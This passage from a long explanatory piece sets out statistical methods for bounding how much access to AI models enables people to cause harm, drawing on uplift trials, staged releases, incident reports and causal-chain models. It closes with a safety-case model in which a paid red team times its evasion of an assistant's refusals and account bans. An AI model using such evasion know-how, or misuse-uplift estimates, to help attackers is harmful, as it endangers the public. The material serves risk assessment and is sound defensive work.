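Li, Mao and Pearl (2022), in *Probabilities of Causation: Adequate Size of Experimental and Observational Samples*, calculate how many people researchers need to estimate the bounds on PNS to within five percentage points at the 95% level. The worst case requires 6,147 people in the trial and another 6,147 in the observational study. The calculation adds up the largest possible errors in four estimated rates, although these errors rarely all fall in the same direction. Based on simulations with two invented models, they recommend about 1,537 people in each study.

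In *General sample size analysis for probabilities of causation*, Cheng, Mao and colleagues (2026) reduce the worst-case requirement to 1,921 people in each sample by allowing independent errors to partly cancel out. (This Cheng is a statistician, not the psychologist who proposed causal power.) In their simulations, the average error fell below five points with fewer than 300 people in each sample. Average error is a weaker standard, since individual studies can miss by much more.

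Their method also covers PN and PS, whose bounds are fractions, as long as the denominators are not close to zero. For the population with 20% take-up, it gives a margin of about four points around each end of the 18–24% interval, with 1,921 people in each sample and half of the trial participants receiving access. The eight-week laboratory trial gave AI models to 77 people, and a trial of that size would leave a margin of about 13 points, however large the observational study was.

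A margin of five percentage points is also useless for rare harms. In the leukaemia data, PS was 0.000163, and the margin is about 300 times as large.

The bounds are also not smooth where they switch from one expression to another, such as where a negative lower bound is replaced by zero. *Statistical inference for the probability of necessity for causal attribution* (2025) explains that this makes the bounds hard to estimate and complicates confidence intervals. Suppose that giving everyone access would leave the overall outcome rate unchanged, so that the lower bound on PS is zero. Chance will make some estimates positive and others negative, and replacing the negative ones with zero makes the average estimate too high.

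Cheng and colleagues offer a simulation method for such cases, where the standard bootstrap (repeatedly resampling the data) fails. They expect exact ties between expressions to be rare. But a tie can occur when access has no effect, and researchers run safety trials partly to find out whether that is true.

### Several levels of access

People rarely choose between one AI model and nothing. They may have no model, an older one or a newer one, and Li and Pearl (2024), in *Probabilities of Causation with Nonbinary Treatment and Effect*, extend the bounds to such choices. Suppose a person has access level $x_p$ and no outcome. The probability that level $x_j$ would have produced the outcome is at most

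$$\frac{P(y_{x_j}) - P(x_j,y)}{P(x_p,y')}$$

and at least

$$\frac{P(y_{x_j}) - P(x_j,y) - \left[1 - P(x_j) - P(x_p,y')\right]}{P(x_p,y')}$$

again cut off at 0 and 1. The part in square brackets is the share of people who neither have level $x_j$ nor belong to the group in question. They might account for some of the successes in the trial, so the lower bound has to allow for them.

In an invented example in the paper, Bob took a job-search course at institute A and didn't find a job. Institute C looks best in the observational data, where 599 of its 622 students (96%) found jobs. In a trial, only 50.3% of the people assigned to C did. The students who chose C and found jobs make up 49.9% of the 1,200 people observed, so only 0.4% of the population could be people who went elsewhere but would have found a job through C. Bob's chance of finding a job at C would therefore have been at most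 4.2%. At institute B, only 9% of the students who chose it found jobs, but 78% of the people assigned to it in the trial did. Bob's chance there would have been at least 72%.

The bounds can be much wider when there are several levels. Suppose, in another invented case, that 5% of people have a new AI model, 45% have an older one and 50% have none. The shares completing a task are 40%, 10% and 4% respectively, and a trial finds that 25% of a random sample complete it with the new model. The new model would then enable between 19% and 26% of the people who lack it and do not complete the task. But among users of the older model who do not complete the task, the interval is 0% to 57%, because the enabled people might all have the older model or all have no model. A company deciding whether to upgrade its existing users would learn more from a trial on those users.

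It is harder still to answer questions about three or more possible outcomes for the same person, such as what share of people would fail with no model, fail with the older one and succeed with the newer one. Li and Pearl give bounds for such questions, but the bounds are not sharp. Balke's method would give sharp bounds, but with ten levels of access and ten possible outcomes it requires solving a linear programme with 100 billion variables. Shu and Li prove that a set of formulas published earlier in 2026 gives sharp bounds for any number of levels, so researchers with trial and observational data no longer need to solve that programme.

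## What can be done when no trial can be run

### Three obstacles to a trial

A trial of real attacks would have to let some of them happen, so anyone estimating PS for the harm itself has to rely on what people do with access outside a study.

The people of concern are also hard to recruit, since someone planning an attack has little reason to volunteer for research on it. Writing for METR (2026), which measures what AI systems can do, one of the researchers behind the eight-week laboratory trial expects trials with teams of experts to be substantially harder than trials with novices. Experts are harder to recruit, success is difficult to define for research nobody has done before, and dual-use work, which can serve harmful as well as useful ends, needs closer oversight.

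Volunteers may refuse to join a comparison group once AI is part of their daily work. METR (2026) had this problem in a study of software developers that began in August 2025. The developers listed tasks from their own projects, and METR randomly allowed or forbade AI for each task. The study included 57 developers and more than 800 tasks, but more people than before declined to take part because they did not want to work without AI. Of the developers METR surveyed, 30% to 50% said they had held back some tasks for the same reason. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably made the problem worse.

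METR estimated that AI shortened tasks by 18% for developers from its earlier study and by 4% for new recruits, but both confidence intervals include zero. METR considers these estimates unreliable and probably too low.

METR measured working time, but the same selection would distort PS. Suppose developers have 100 tasks, of which they would finish 40 only with AI, 30 either way and 30 neither way. PS is 40/70, or 57%. If they keep half of the 40 out of the trial, the estimate falls to 20/50, or 40%. Some developers also left tasks unfinished when METR assigned those tasks to be done without AI. That raises the estimate, because a task that someone could have finished but chose not to looks like one that AI enabled.

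METR is considering other designs, including shorter experiments with higher pay. Another option is to assign each developer to work either entirely with AI or entirely without it. Developers could then no longer hold back individual tasks, but even fewer might sign up.

Questionnaires do not need a comparison group. In a May survey, METR (2026) asked people how much AI tools had changed the value of their work, and the median answers ranged from 1.4 to 2 times. METR's staff gave the lowest answers of any group, possibly because they knew of earlier gaps between perceived and actual gains. PS is also harder to estimate this way than PN, because people who have never had the tool would have to guess what they would do with it, while for PN users can try to imagine working without it.

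The main alternative to a trial is to use records of people who chose whether to get access. These records don't exist before release, and on their own they are consistent with any value of PS, so an analyst has to add an assumption about how people with and without access differ.

### Comparing people who are alike

If more skilled people are more likely to seek access, an analyst can compare users with non-users at the same skill level. Kuroki and Cai (2012), in *Stratified Analysis of "Probabilities of Causation"*, use covariates (characteristics measured for each person) to narrow the bounds on PN, PS and PNS. Mueller (2021), in *Estimating Individualized Causes of Effects by Leveraging Population Data*, sets out the calculation for PN and notes that swapping the symbols gives PS.

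The method calculates bounds within each group and then averages them. The invented population with 20% take-up could divide by skill as follows:

| Group | Have access | Of these, complete the task | No access | Of these, complete the task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skilled | 120 | 108 (90%) | 80 | 40 (50%) |
| Unskilled | 80 | 12 (15%) | 720 | 0 (0%) |

Suppose skill is the only relevant difference between users and non-users, so that exogeneity holds within each skill group. The bounds for a trial then apply to each group separately. PS is between 80% and 100% for skilled people and exactly 15% for unskilled people, because no unskilled person completes the task without access. Of the 760 people who lack access and do not complete the task, 40 are skilled and 720 are unskilled. Access would enable 32 to 40 of the skilled people and 108 of the unskilled people to complete it, or 140 to 148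 in total, so overall PS is between 18.4% and 19.5%.

For the same population, combining a trial with observation gave a range of 18% to 24%. The lower end stays the same because access raises the completion rate in both groups. The upper end falls because 90% of skilled people complete the task with access, so access can prevent at most 10% of them from completing it.

The average must use each group's share of the people with neither access nor outcome. Weighting by the whole population (200 skilled and 800 unskilled) would instead give 28% to 32%, because skilled people are a much larger share of the population than of the people PS applies to.

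The narrow interval depends entirely on the assumption that skill is the only relevant difference. If the 80 unskilled people with access were also unusually determined, and only 5% of the other 720 would complete the task with access, PS would be between 9% and 10%. The table would look the same, and a larger sample would make the interval more precise without correcting it.

Mueller therefore requires the covariates to meet the back-door criterion, a condition from the theory of causal diagrams. Here it means roughly that the covariates account for every common cause of access and outcome, and that access doesn't affect them. Skill measured after a year of using an AI model would not meet the criterion, because using the model may have improved that skill. *Statistical Analysis of ‘Probabilities of Causation’ Using Co-variate Information* (2011) also gives criteria for choosing covariates.

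An analyst can assume monotonicity in some groups and not in others. For example, skilled people may be good at spotting bad advice. If access never prevents them from completing the task, PS in this population is exactly 18.4%, because unskilled people never complete the task without access, so access can't prevent them from completing it.

Data on several covariates often come from separate sources. One survey might record only skill and another only money. Xie and Li (2026), in *Bounding Probabilities of Causation with Partial Causal Diagrams*, enter each known frequency as a constraint in a linear programme, which finds the smallest and largest values of the probability of causation that fit all the constraints. Adding a survey can only narrow this interval or leave it unchanged. Without a trial, though, the covariates still have to account for the confounding.

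Xie and Li also add mediators, the steps through which access has its effect, such as getting a workable plan. Knowing how many people get a plan with and without access, and how many people with a plan succeed, can narrow the bounds further. This requires assuming that the covariates capture any trait that affects both getting a plan and carrying it out. Persistence could affect both, for example, and a survey that records only skill would miss it. Xie and Li state their results for PNS, but the same constraints also give bounds on PS.

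### Staged releases and outages

Sometimes an event changes who has access to a capability for reasons unrelated to anyone's aims or skills. For example, a company might release an AI model to a random half of its accounts first. Statisticians call such an event an instrument if it affects the outcome only by changing access.

Suppose 1,000 people get the early offer, and another 1,000 don't get it and have no access elsewhere. As in the population above, 200 of those with the offer take it up, and 120 of these complete the task. Of the other 800, 40 complete it. In the group without the offer, 100 of the 1,000 complete it.

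Because the company chose at random, the group without the offer also contains about 200 people who would have taken it up. The other 800 should account for about 40 of that group's 100 completions, which leaves 60 for these 200. So among people who take up the offer, access raises the completion rate from 30% to 60%. Of the 140 who would fail without access, it enables between 60 and 120 to succeed, so the PS for this group is between 43% and 86%.

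The data don't show what the 800 people who ignore the offer would do with access. In the group without the offer, 900 people fail, and 760 of them would have ignored it. Access could enable all of the 760 or none, so PS for the 900 is anywhere from 7% to 98%. This uncertainty matters less if a company plans to make the same offer to everyone, since these people would again ignore it, but it matters a great deal if the company plans to build the model into software they already use.

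Alexander Balke and Judea Pearl worked out the general case, in which some people get access without the offer. People can respond to the offer in four ways: take up access only with it, only without it, always or never. People in each of these categories may belong to any of the four response types, which makes 16 groups of unknown size. The observed frequencies give six independent equations, and a linear programme finds the range of the average effect. In the example, access raises the completion rate of the whole population by between 2 and 82 percentage points. The same programme can bound the number of enabled people, and the interval shrinks as more people take up the offer. If everyone with the offer took it up and nobody else had access, the staged release would be equivalent to an ordinary trial.

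The data can refute the assumptions about the instrument. If those assumptions held, at least about 40 people without the offer should have completed the task, because 40 people completed it after ignoring the offer. If only 30 had, then either the difference was due to chance, the two groups differed from the start, or the offer affected people in some way other than through access.

Real releases can easily break these assumptions. A company that starts with trusted customers is choosing people partly by their aims, and early users can share answers with people who are still waiting. An outage takes access away from people who had it, so it provides evidence about PN. Users who wait a day, switch to another model or rely on what they have already learned will still succeed, which makes access look less necessary than it was.

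Detecting rare harms also requires enormous samples. Suppose that 10 people in a million do harm without access, 20 in a million do so with it, and one in five people offered access accepts. A group offered access and a group not offered it would then differ by two cases per million. A study would need about 43 million people in each group for an 80% chance of detecting that difference at the usual 5% significance level.

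### Assuming how non-users would respond

Without a good covariate or instrument, an analyst can state how different users and non-users might be and calculate PS for each possibility. This is a sensitivity analysis. Let $k$ be the completion rate that non-users would reach with access, divided by the rate among actual users. Under monotonicity,

$$PS = \frac{k\,P(y \mid x) - P(y \mid x')}{1 - P(y \mid x')}$$

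In the population with 20% take-up, the rates are 60% among users and 5% among non-users.

| $k$ | Non-users' rate if given access | PS with monotonicity | PS without monotonicity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 58% | 58% to 63% |
| 0.5 | 30% | 26% | 26% to 32% |
| 0.375 | 22.5% | 18% | 18% to 24% |
| 0.2 | 12% | 7% | 7% to 13% |

The row for 0.375 matches what the trial implied for this population. Without the trial, the data give no reason to prefer that row. The choice of $k$ changes PS far more than assuming monotonicity does.

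An analyst can also work backwards from a decision. Suppose a company would restrict access if PS were above 10%. Under monotonicity, PS reaches 10% when $k$ is 0.24, so the company only has to judge whether non-users would do more than about a quarter as well as users. Without monotonicity, PS could exceed 10% for any $k$ above 0.16.

Data on people who adopted the model late can help with that judgment. If early adopters complete the task 60% of the time and later ones 30%, the people who still lack access may do even worse, which would suggest a $k$ below 0.5. But $k$ can also be greater than 1. People with serious harmful aims might avoid a commercial model because the company monitors its use, then get access when someone publishes a similar model that they can run privately. A sensitivity analysis that stops at $k = 1$ implicitly rules this out.

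### What incident reports can show

Incident reports can include the people PN applies to, who had access and caused harm. An investigator can read an attacker's conversations with a model, check what the attacker already knew, and judge whether the attack would have happened anyway. The people PS applies to caused no harm, so they never appear in an incident report.

In the population with 20% take-up, reports of every completed task would cover 160 people, 120 of whom (75%) had access. That percentage doesn't show how risky access is, because it leaves out people who had access and did not complete the task. There were 80 such people, so the completion rate with access is 60%. If there had been 1,080, the reports would be identical but the rate would be 10%. Even under exogeneity and monotonicity, PS would be 58% in the original population and 5% in the larger one. Estimating PS therefore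 requires counts of the people who did no harm, both with and without access.

A case-control study, which compares people who had the outcome with a sample of people who did not, can partly substitute for a trial. If the harm is rare and there is no confounding, the odds ratio alone gives a lower bound on the probability of necessity. The probability of sufficiency also depends on the baseline risk, so it requires an outside estimate of how common the harm is.

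*Evaluation of "Probabilities of Causation" in Case-Control Studies* gives conditions for calculating the measures from such data when there is confounding. It uses either two proxy covariates, which are indirect signs of a cause that can't be measured directly, or one proxy and an instrument. *Identification and Estimation of "Probabilities of Causation" in the Presence of Confounding* does the same for studies with selection bias. The approach seems well suited to a user's aims, although any proxy for them must meet strict conditions.

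Selection bias is likely in incident reports because companies can search their own logs for misuse but have no logs for attackers who used other tools. If all 120 completions with access are reported but only half of the 40 without it, access is involved in 86% of reported completions, compared with 75% of all completions.

An absence of incidents can be more informative than a list of them. Suppose 300 million people have used a model and nobody has caused a particular kind of harm with it. Then, with 95% confidence, the rate among users is below one in 100 million, a tighter upper bound than any trial could provide. This bound holds only if someone would have noticed the harm and traced it to the model, and if users have had enough time to carry it out. Applying the bound to non-users also requires a value of $k$. If non-users were ten times as dangerous as users, the bound would be one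 in 10 million.

### Applying an old trial to a new model

The eight-week laboratory trial cost $1.9 million and took a team of four more than a year. Four leading AI models came out while it was running. According to METR's published lessons, companies typically have days or a few weeks between finishing a model's training and planning its release, so a trial of every model is infeasible.

The proposed alternative is to run a trial about every six months to check whether the quicker tests that companies run on each model accurately predict what people can do with it. If decision-makers needed constant evidence, researchers could keep recruiting participants as new models appeared. The proposal depends on companies being able to reverse a release. They can tighten the safeguards on a model they run on their own servers, but they cannot recall one that people have downloaded.

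Researchers could also reuse the old comparison group. The trial established how often novices succeed with only the internet, which experts had disagreed about. A later study could give a new model to other novices and compare their success rate with the earlier one. No one would have to work without AI, but the comparison would be valid only if the new volunteers resembled the old ones and the internet were as useful as it was then.

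In *Bounding the Causal Impact of ML-assisted Decision-Making via Counterfactual Correctness*, Zhang, Skalnes and colleagues (2026) propose a method that needs no new participants. Their example is a model that suggests diagnoses to radiologists. A trial records each patient's scan, the old model's suggestion, the correct diagnosis and the outcome. Researchers can later run a new model on the same scans to see which patients it would have diagnosed correctly.

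The researchers assume that a correct suggestion never leads to a worse outcome than a wrong one. They also assume that people trust a model more if it is more accurate on the kind of case in front of them. Greater trust improves the outcome when the suggestion is correct and worsens it when wrong. The researchers can also assume that a model's accuracy makes no difference when it offers no suggestion, which lets them use data from patients whose doctors had no model.

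In a hypothetical trial, 100 novices use an old model for a task that depends on one choice, and the new model is more accurate for everyone.

| Advice on the choice | People | Completed with the old model | Would complete with the new model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both models right | 40 | 20 | 20 to 40 |
| Only the new model right | 40 | 2 | 2 to 40 |
| Both models wrong | 20 | 1 | 0 to 1 |
| Total | 100 | 23 | 22 to 81 |

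The low end of the new model's range, 22, is below the old model's 23 because the one person who succeeded by ignoring bad advice might trust the new model more, follow the advice and fail. If 10% complete the task without any model, the probability of sufficiency was between 14% and 26% for the old model and is between 13% and 90% for the new one. Better advice could produce a large increase, but these assumptions don't guarantee any increase.

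If the trial included two models, researchers can test the assumptions by looking at cases where only one model was right. If outcomes in those cases were better with the wrong model, by more than chance would explain, then correct suggestions can do harm. Zhang, Skalnes and colleagues caution that passing this test proves little, because an assumption that holds for the models in the trial may fail for later ones.

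The method works best for diagnosis, where the correct answer is eventually known for every patient and doesn't depend on the model's output. A conversation with a chatbot is harder to replay because each question depends on the previous answer, so a participant with a better model would soon have asked different questions. Long tasks also involve many choices, often with more than one acceptable answer.

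### Why novices with AI models failed

One step of the laboratory trial did have a known correct answer. In the molecular cloning task, participants had to choose materials and a method on a computer before doing the laboratory work. Of the 77 people with models, 60 requested materials, and Hong and colleagues counted 56 of those requests as correct. Only 12 people completed the task, so most of the failures seemed to come from a lack of practical skill.

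Researchers from SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, and RAND re-examined the participants' notebooks and their conversations with the models. *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026) reports that many of the 56 had requested wrong materials along with the right ones. In their last attempt, 27 of the 60 used a wrong combination, and another four used the wrong method. Of the remaining 29 people, who could have succeeded, 12 did (41%). The original count would have given 12 of 56 (21%).

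The 41% does not show what would have happened if everyone had received correct advice. Random assignment created the group of 77, but the 29 ended up in theirs through their own choices. They may have been more careful or more persistent, which would also have helped them in the laboratory. Rodriguez and colleagues acknowledge that the others might have failed the laboratory work anyway, and write only that the success rate for the practical step could be as high as 41%.

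A sensitivity analysis can show how much this matters. Suppose a better model had corrected all 31 people who chose wrongly and changed nothing else. The table uses the 18.4% success rate of the group without models as the baseline and ignores sampling error.

| Success of the 31 in the laboratory | Overall success with models | Bounds on PS |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 16% | 0% to 19% |
| 20% | 24% | 6% to 29% |
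| 41%, as for the other 29 | 32% | 17% to 40% |

The first row shows the result of the actual trial. If the 31 were as capable as the 29, correcting this one step would roughly double the cap on the probability of sufficiency.

Rodriguez and colleagues found that AI models from 2026 avoid several serious mistakes that the mid-2025 models made, and that the older models handled poorly written questions much less well. They suggest that future trials could find greater uplift, which is plausible and weakens the case for treating the 2025 result as a lasting limit on what novices can do. But they compared the models' advice and didn't measure whether novices would follow better advice or succeed in the laboratory.

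The newer models also still make mistakes when designing a whole experiment. *BenchBench-Cloning* (2026) tests AI models on molecular cloning without human participants. The best system, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, scored 30.6% overall and passed 27% of the tasks that required a complete protocol. Given ten attempts at each, it solved 36 of the 50 protocol tasks at least once. Failures came more often from skipping checks that an experienced biologist would routinely make than from a lack of basic knowledge, which was rarely the cause. Someone who can recognise a correct protocol could therefore get much more out of the model than a novice who has to trust the first answer. This means that even a trial of the newest model with novices could understate PS for people with more training.

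## From study participants to harm in the world

The people in the eight-week laboratory trial had agreed to attempt the tasks, and the researchers gave them a laboratory, equipment and harmless materials. An attacker would have to want to cause harm and then find a laboratory, equipment and materials without that help. The trial's PS therefore applies to people who already have much of what the task requires. PS for a real harm applies to everyone who has no access to the AI model and does no harm, and most of those people also lack other things the harm requires.

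### Sufficient causes and their components

In 1976 the epidemiologist Kenneth Rothman proposed a model that makes this difference precise. *Causation and Causal Inference in Epidemiology* (Rothman and Greenland, 2005) defines a sufficient cause as a minimal set of conditions and events that inevitably produces the outcome. Each member of the set is a component cause, and if any one is missing, the set no longer produces the outcome. The transplant and the allergy in Hernán and Robins's example are component causes.

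An outcome can have several sufficient causes. One sufficient cause of an attack might combine a harmful aim, money, materials, practical skill and access to an AI model's advice. Another might include years of training instead of that access. Among people who have neither access nor the outcome, the probability of sufficiency (PS) is the share who have every other component of at least one sufficient cause that includes access. PS can therefore rise because materials become cheaper, even if the AI model stays the same.

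A trial can't show the effect of a causal component that all its participants share. Cheng would call such a component an enabling condition. Rothman and Greenland retell the example of a farmer whose chickens all belong to a strain that develops yellow legs when fed yellow corn. The farmer feeds some birds yellow corn and others white corn, and concludes that diet alone causes yellow legs. In an uplift trial, the shared components are the materials and the willingness to try.

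### A chain of four steps

Suppose that a harm requires a person to have a harmful aim, obtain materials, make a workable plan and carry it out. In an invented population, 10% of people have the aim (unrealistically many, to keep the numbers readable), 30% can get the materials and 50% have the practical skill. Access raises the share with a workable plan from 20% to 80% and affects nothing else. If the steps are independent, their probabilities multiply:

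| | Planning step | Whole chain |
|---|---|---|
| Rate without access | 20% | 0.3% |
| Rate with access | 80% | 1.2% |
| Risk ratio | 4 | 4 |
| Risk difference | 60 points | 0.9 points |
| PS if access never prevents success | 0.75 | 0.009 |

The other three steps multiply both rates by 0.10 × 0.30 × 0.50 = 0.015. This factor cancels out of the risk ratio but not out of PS, which falls to about one eightieth of its value for the planning step. A study of planning could therefore correctly report that access quadruples success and is enough for three in four of those who would otherwise fail, even though access would be enough for fewer than one person in 100 to cause the harm itself.

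PS also depends on the population chosen. Among people with a harmful aim, access raises the rate from 3% to 12%, so PS is 9.3%, about ten times the PS for the whole population. Either way, access adds 9,000 cases per million people in the whole population. It is a mistake to multiply the PS for would-be attackers by the size of the whole population, or the PS for a study task by the size of either group.

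*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* warns about outcome measures that cover only the part of a task that a model makes easier. It makes sense for researchers to study planning here, because they expect an effect there, but the resulting 0.75 is little evidence about the materials and practical skill that an attacker would also need.

### When the steps depend on one another

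Real steps are rarely independent. Different causal mechanisms for an outcome often share components, so someone susceptible to one mechanism is more likely to be susceptible to another. *How many are affected?* gives the example of tonsillitis, where the shared component is the presence of tonsils. Money has a similar role in an attack, because it can pay for both materials and training.

Suppose people with a harmful aim look for materials, which raises the share who can get some from 30% to 60%. Both rates for the chain double, to 0.6% and 2.4%. The risk ratio is still 4, but PS is now 1.8%.

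The risk ratio changes too if the dependence involves the step that access affects. Suppose 40% of practically skilled people have a workable plan without access and 90% have one with it. For unskilled people, the figures are 0% and 70%. The averages are still 20% and 80%, so a trial of planning would give the same result as before. But only skilled people can carry out a plan, and access helps them less. The rates for the whole chain are 0.6% without access and 1.35% with it, which makes the risk ratio 2.25 and PS about 0.75%.

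In a more extreme case, the 10% with a harmful aim also have the materials and skill, and they all need access to make a plan. PS could then be 10%. If they can all make a plan without access, PS is zero. Separate studies of the four steps could not distinguish these cases.

The laboratory trial provides some evidence that people who succeeded at one task were more likely to succeed at the others. If the three central tasks were independent, the success rates that Hong and colleagues found would imply that 2.0% of participants with models and 1.2% of those without would complete all three. The actual figures were 5.2% and 6.6%, a total of nine people rather than the expected two to three. Multiplying the separate rates would also have suggested that models helped overall, although slightly fewer people completed all three tasks with models than without. Having the same people attempt the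 steps in sequence, as this trial did, avoids the problem for those steps.

Access can also affect several steps. If it raised the share of people with practical skill from 50% to 75% as well, the rate with access would be 1.8%, the risk ratio 6 and PS 1.5%. It could even affect the aim, because a person who had dismissed an attack as hopeless might reconsider.

Finally, people who fail may try again. With three independent attempts at a plan, 49% would succeed without access and 99% with it. The risk ratio falls to about 2 because repeated attempts partly substitute for the model's help, and PS for the chain falls from 0.90% to 0.76%.

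In *Intervention and Conditioning in Causal Bayesian Networks*, Galhotra and Halpern (2024) make a different independence assumption, that whether a person would succeed with access is independent of whether the same person would succeed without it. Under this assumption, PS for the planning step is exactly 80% rather than an interval. They caution that the assumption can fail when a hidden factor affects both outcomes. Skill is an obvious candidate, so the assumption is doubtful here unless researchers have measured skill.

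### Carrying a result to people with another baseline

Suppose that a trial finds that 5% of novices complete a task without access and 24% with it. A company wants to know what would happen with trained people, half of whom can complete the task on their own. The prediction depends on which measure of the effect stays the same:

| Measure assumed constant | Value among novices | Predicted rate for trained people with access |
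|---|---|---|
| Causal power | 0.20 | 60% |
| Risk difference | 19 points | 69% |
| Odds ratio | 6 | 86% |
| Risk ratio | 4.8 | 240% |

The last prediction is impossible, but the other three are all arithmetically valid.

An analyst could instead try to carry over the outcome rates themselves, an approach that *Risk ratio, odds ratio, risk difference* (2023) compares with carrying over an effect. Carrying over the rates requires data on every characteristic that affects the outcome and differs between the populations, while carrying over an effect requires data only on the differing characteristics that change the effect. The standard method also requires that everyone in the new population could have been in the trial. The laboratory trial included only novices, so no reweighting of its participants could represent experts, and a prediction for experts has to rely on an assumption about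 how the effect carries over.

Cinelli and Pearl (2020), in *Generalizing Experimental Results by Leveraging Knowledge of Mechanisms*, use Russian roulette to show when constant causal power is the right assumption. In an imaginary trial in Los Angeles, 17.5% of people made to play die, compared with 1% of those who don't play. In New York, where nobody plays, 5% die over the same period. The causal power of the game is 0.165/0.99, or one in six, which is the chance of hitting the loaded chamber. If everyone in New York had to play, one sixth of the 95% who would otherwise survive would die, bringing total deaths to 20.8%. A constant risk ratio would predict 87.5%.

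In the game, bad luck and bad health kill independently, either is enough to kill, and only health differs between the cities. The prediction of 20.8% depends on these three facts, which make PS the same in both cities. PS would differ if the revolvers in New York had a different number of chambers.

### The argument for constant power

Huitfeldt, Fox and colleagues (2021) argue in *Shall we count the living or the dead?* that many side effects work in a similar way to the revolver, though medical examples are rarely as clear. Their title comes from Mindel Sheps's 1958 paper on the formula. They use the survival ratio, the share of people without the outcome under treatment divided by the share without it when untreated. This ratio equals one minus causal power, so if either is constant, both are.

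One of their examples is anaphylaxis, a severe allergic reaction, after taking penicillin. Causal power is constant if the same share of each population carries genes that make people react to penicillin, and those genes are unrelated to other allergies. For the risk ratio to be constant, some people would need a trait that protects them from every kind of anaphylaxis as long as they avoid penicillin, which is hard to believe. Huitfeldt and colleagues suggest that, because human ancestors never took penicillin, evolution would have spread such a protective trait to everyone, while a gene for penicillin allergy would have made no difference.

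The choice between assuming a constant risk ratio and assuming constant causal power can change medical advice. A study in Israel found that a Covid-19 vaccine multiplied the risk of myocarditis, an inflammation of the heart muscle, by 3.2. For a patient whose risk is already 1%, the predicted risk after vaccination is 3.2% if the risk ratio is constant, but about 1.003% if causal power is constant.

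The same idea has appeared independently in several fields. *Mindel C. Sheps* (2022) lists entomology, toxicology, psychology, philosophy, computer science and epidemiology.

Huitfeldt and colleagues also show that equal susceptibility cannot explain a constant odds ratio. Controlling for enough factors to make the odds ratio constant would also make every other measure constant. This is a reason not to use an odds ratio, such as the 4.16 from the study of computer-based biology tasks, to predict results for another group.

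But their case against a constant risk ratio is weaker for AI. Lacking a workable plan prevents an attack that requires one, whereas people who avoid penicillin can still have an allergic reaction to nuts. In the four-step chain, suppose that a second population can get materials twice as easily. Its rates are 0.6% without access and 2.4% with it. The risk ratio is still 4, but causal power has doubled from 0.9% to 1.8%. Rothman and Greenland's hypothetical cancer rates follow the same pattern, with smoking raising the annual rate from 1 to 4 per 100,000 among people who don't drink alcohol and from 3 to 12 among those who do. Cinelli and Pearl also describe a condition under which PN, rather than PS, is the same across populations. If monotonicity holds as well, the risk ratio is then constant.

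If the baselines differ because more people in one group have another way to cause the whole harm, constant power is the better assumption. If they differ because more people in one group have the other components that must combine with access to cause the harm, the risk ratio is more likely to carry over.

Whether we assume constant causal power or a constant risk ratio makes a large difference for dangerous groups. Suppose access raises the rate of some harm from one to four per million people in general, and one group has a rate of 100 per million without access. With access, that group's rate would be 103 per million if power is constant and 400 per million if the risk ratio is constant. If the group is more dangerous because its members have the aims and materials an attack requires, 400 is probably closer to the true rate.

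### Experts who gain nothing, or gain most

For the trained people with a 50% baseline, a constant risk ratio of 4.8 is impossible, but constant power may be wrong too. They may already know everything the model can provide. Access would then have zero causal power for them, and 50% would succeed with it instead of the predicted 60%. Or they may be able to recognise and act on good advice when novices cannot. If 60% of those who would otherwise fail succeeded because of access, the group's success rate would be 80%.

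In both cases, the proportion of people who benefit from access differs between experts and novices. Huitfeldt and colleagues recommend accounting for whatever predicts such differences, which here means estimating causal power separately at each skill level. Causal power can also vary if susceptibility is related to baseline risk. Huitfeldt and colleagues acknowledge that their argument is purely theoretical and call for tests of whether the survival ratio is stable for interventions that increase risk.

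Bad advice could also prevent some people from succeeding. A trial can hardly show whether this happens when only 5% of novices would succeed without access. The observed 24% would also result if access prevented all of that 5% from succeeding and enabled 25% of the rest to succeed. If these probabilities applied to trained people, access would cut their success rate from 50% to 13%. Cinelli and Pearl's bounds for this case run from 13% to 60%, and the 60% requires monotonicity, meaning that access never prevents success.

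A second trial can narrow this down. Suppose that a trial on moderately skilled people finds that 40% succeed without access and 45% with it. Let $s$ be the probability that access enables someone who would otherwise fail, and $r$ the probability that it prevents someone who would otherwise succeed. If both are the same in the two trials,

$$0.05(1-r) + 0.95s = 0.24$$

$$0.40(1-r) + 0.60s = 0.45$$

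The solution is $s = 0.21$ and $r = 0.19$. For people with a 50% baseline, the predicted rate with access is 51%, so access would make almost no difference overall, though it would enable some people and mislead others. Cinelli and Pearl use several trials in this way. A third trial could test the assumption that $s$ and $r$ stay the same.

### A model of expected harm

Expected harm depends on both PS and the number of people who try. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum et al., 2025) combines the two. A safety case is a structured argument that a system is safe enough in a particular setting. The one in this paper is for a hypothetical company whose AI assistant could help novices cause large-scale harm. The company uses safeguards, such as training the assistant to refuse harmful requests and banning accounts, and needs to show that the remaining risk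 is below a threshold.

Their "uplift model" treats time as the cost of causing harm. A time-cost curve, $p(t)$, gives the probability that an attempt succeeds if a person spends time $t$ on it. A willingness-to-pay distribution, $f_T(t)$, describes how much time people will spend. With $a$ attempts a year and damage $D$ from each success, the expected annual harm is

$$R = aD\int_0^\infty p(t)\,f_T(t)\,dt$$

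The company calculates this for a world without the assistant and for a world with it. The difference is the uplift. To account for safeguards, the company pays a group of people, called a red team, to get around them and obtain answers to harmful requests. The time the red team needs shifts the curve, because an attacker who spends a month evading safeguards has a month less for everything else.

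PS enters through the gap between the curves. If the assistant never prevents success, then

$$\text{uplift} = aD\int_0^\infty PS(t)\,[1-p_{\text{none}}(t)]\,f_T(t)\,dt$$

Here $PS(t)$ is the chance that the assistant turns a failed attempt of length $t$ into a successful one, and $p_{\text{none}}(t)$ is the chance of success without it. In an invented example with ten attempts a year, safeguards double the time that any set of requests takes:

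| Time spent | Attempts a year | Success without assistant | Success with assistant, no safeguards | Success with assistant and safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 8 | 0% | 1% | 0.2% |
| 6 months | 2 | 1% | 5% | 3% |
| Expected successes a year | | 0.02 | 0.18 | 0.076 |

With safeguards, the assistant adds 0.056 successes a year, or about one every 18 years. Without them, it would add one about every six years. PS with safeguards is 0.2% for the one-month attempts and 2% for the six-month attempts, so most of the added risk comes from the two patient attackers. (Clymer and colleagues' printed formula for the world without an assistant contains the success curve for an assistant without safeguards. This must be a slip, since it would make the uplift in the example negative.)

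### Which inputs are judgments

Much of the model depends on opinion:

| Input | Source |
|---|---|
| Number of attempts, time people will spend, damage per success, success without the assistant | Judgments of experts on the threat |
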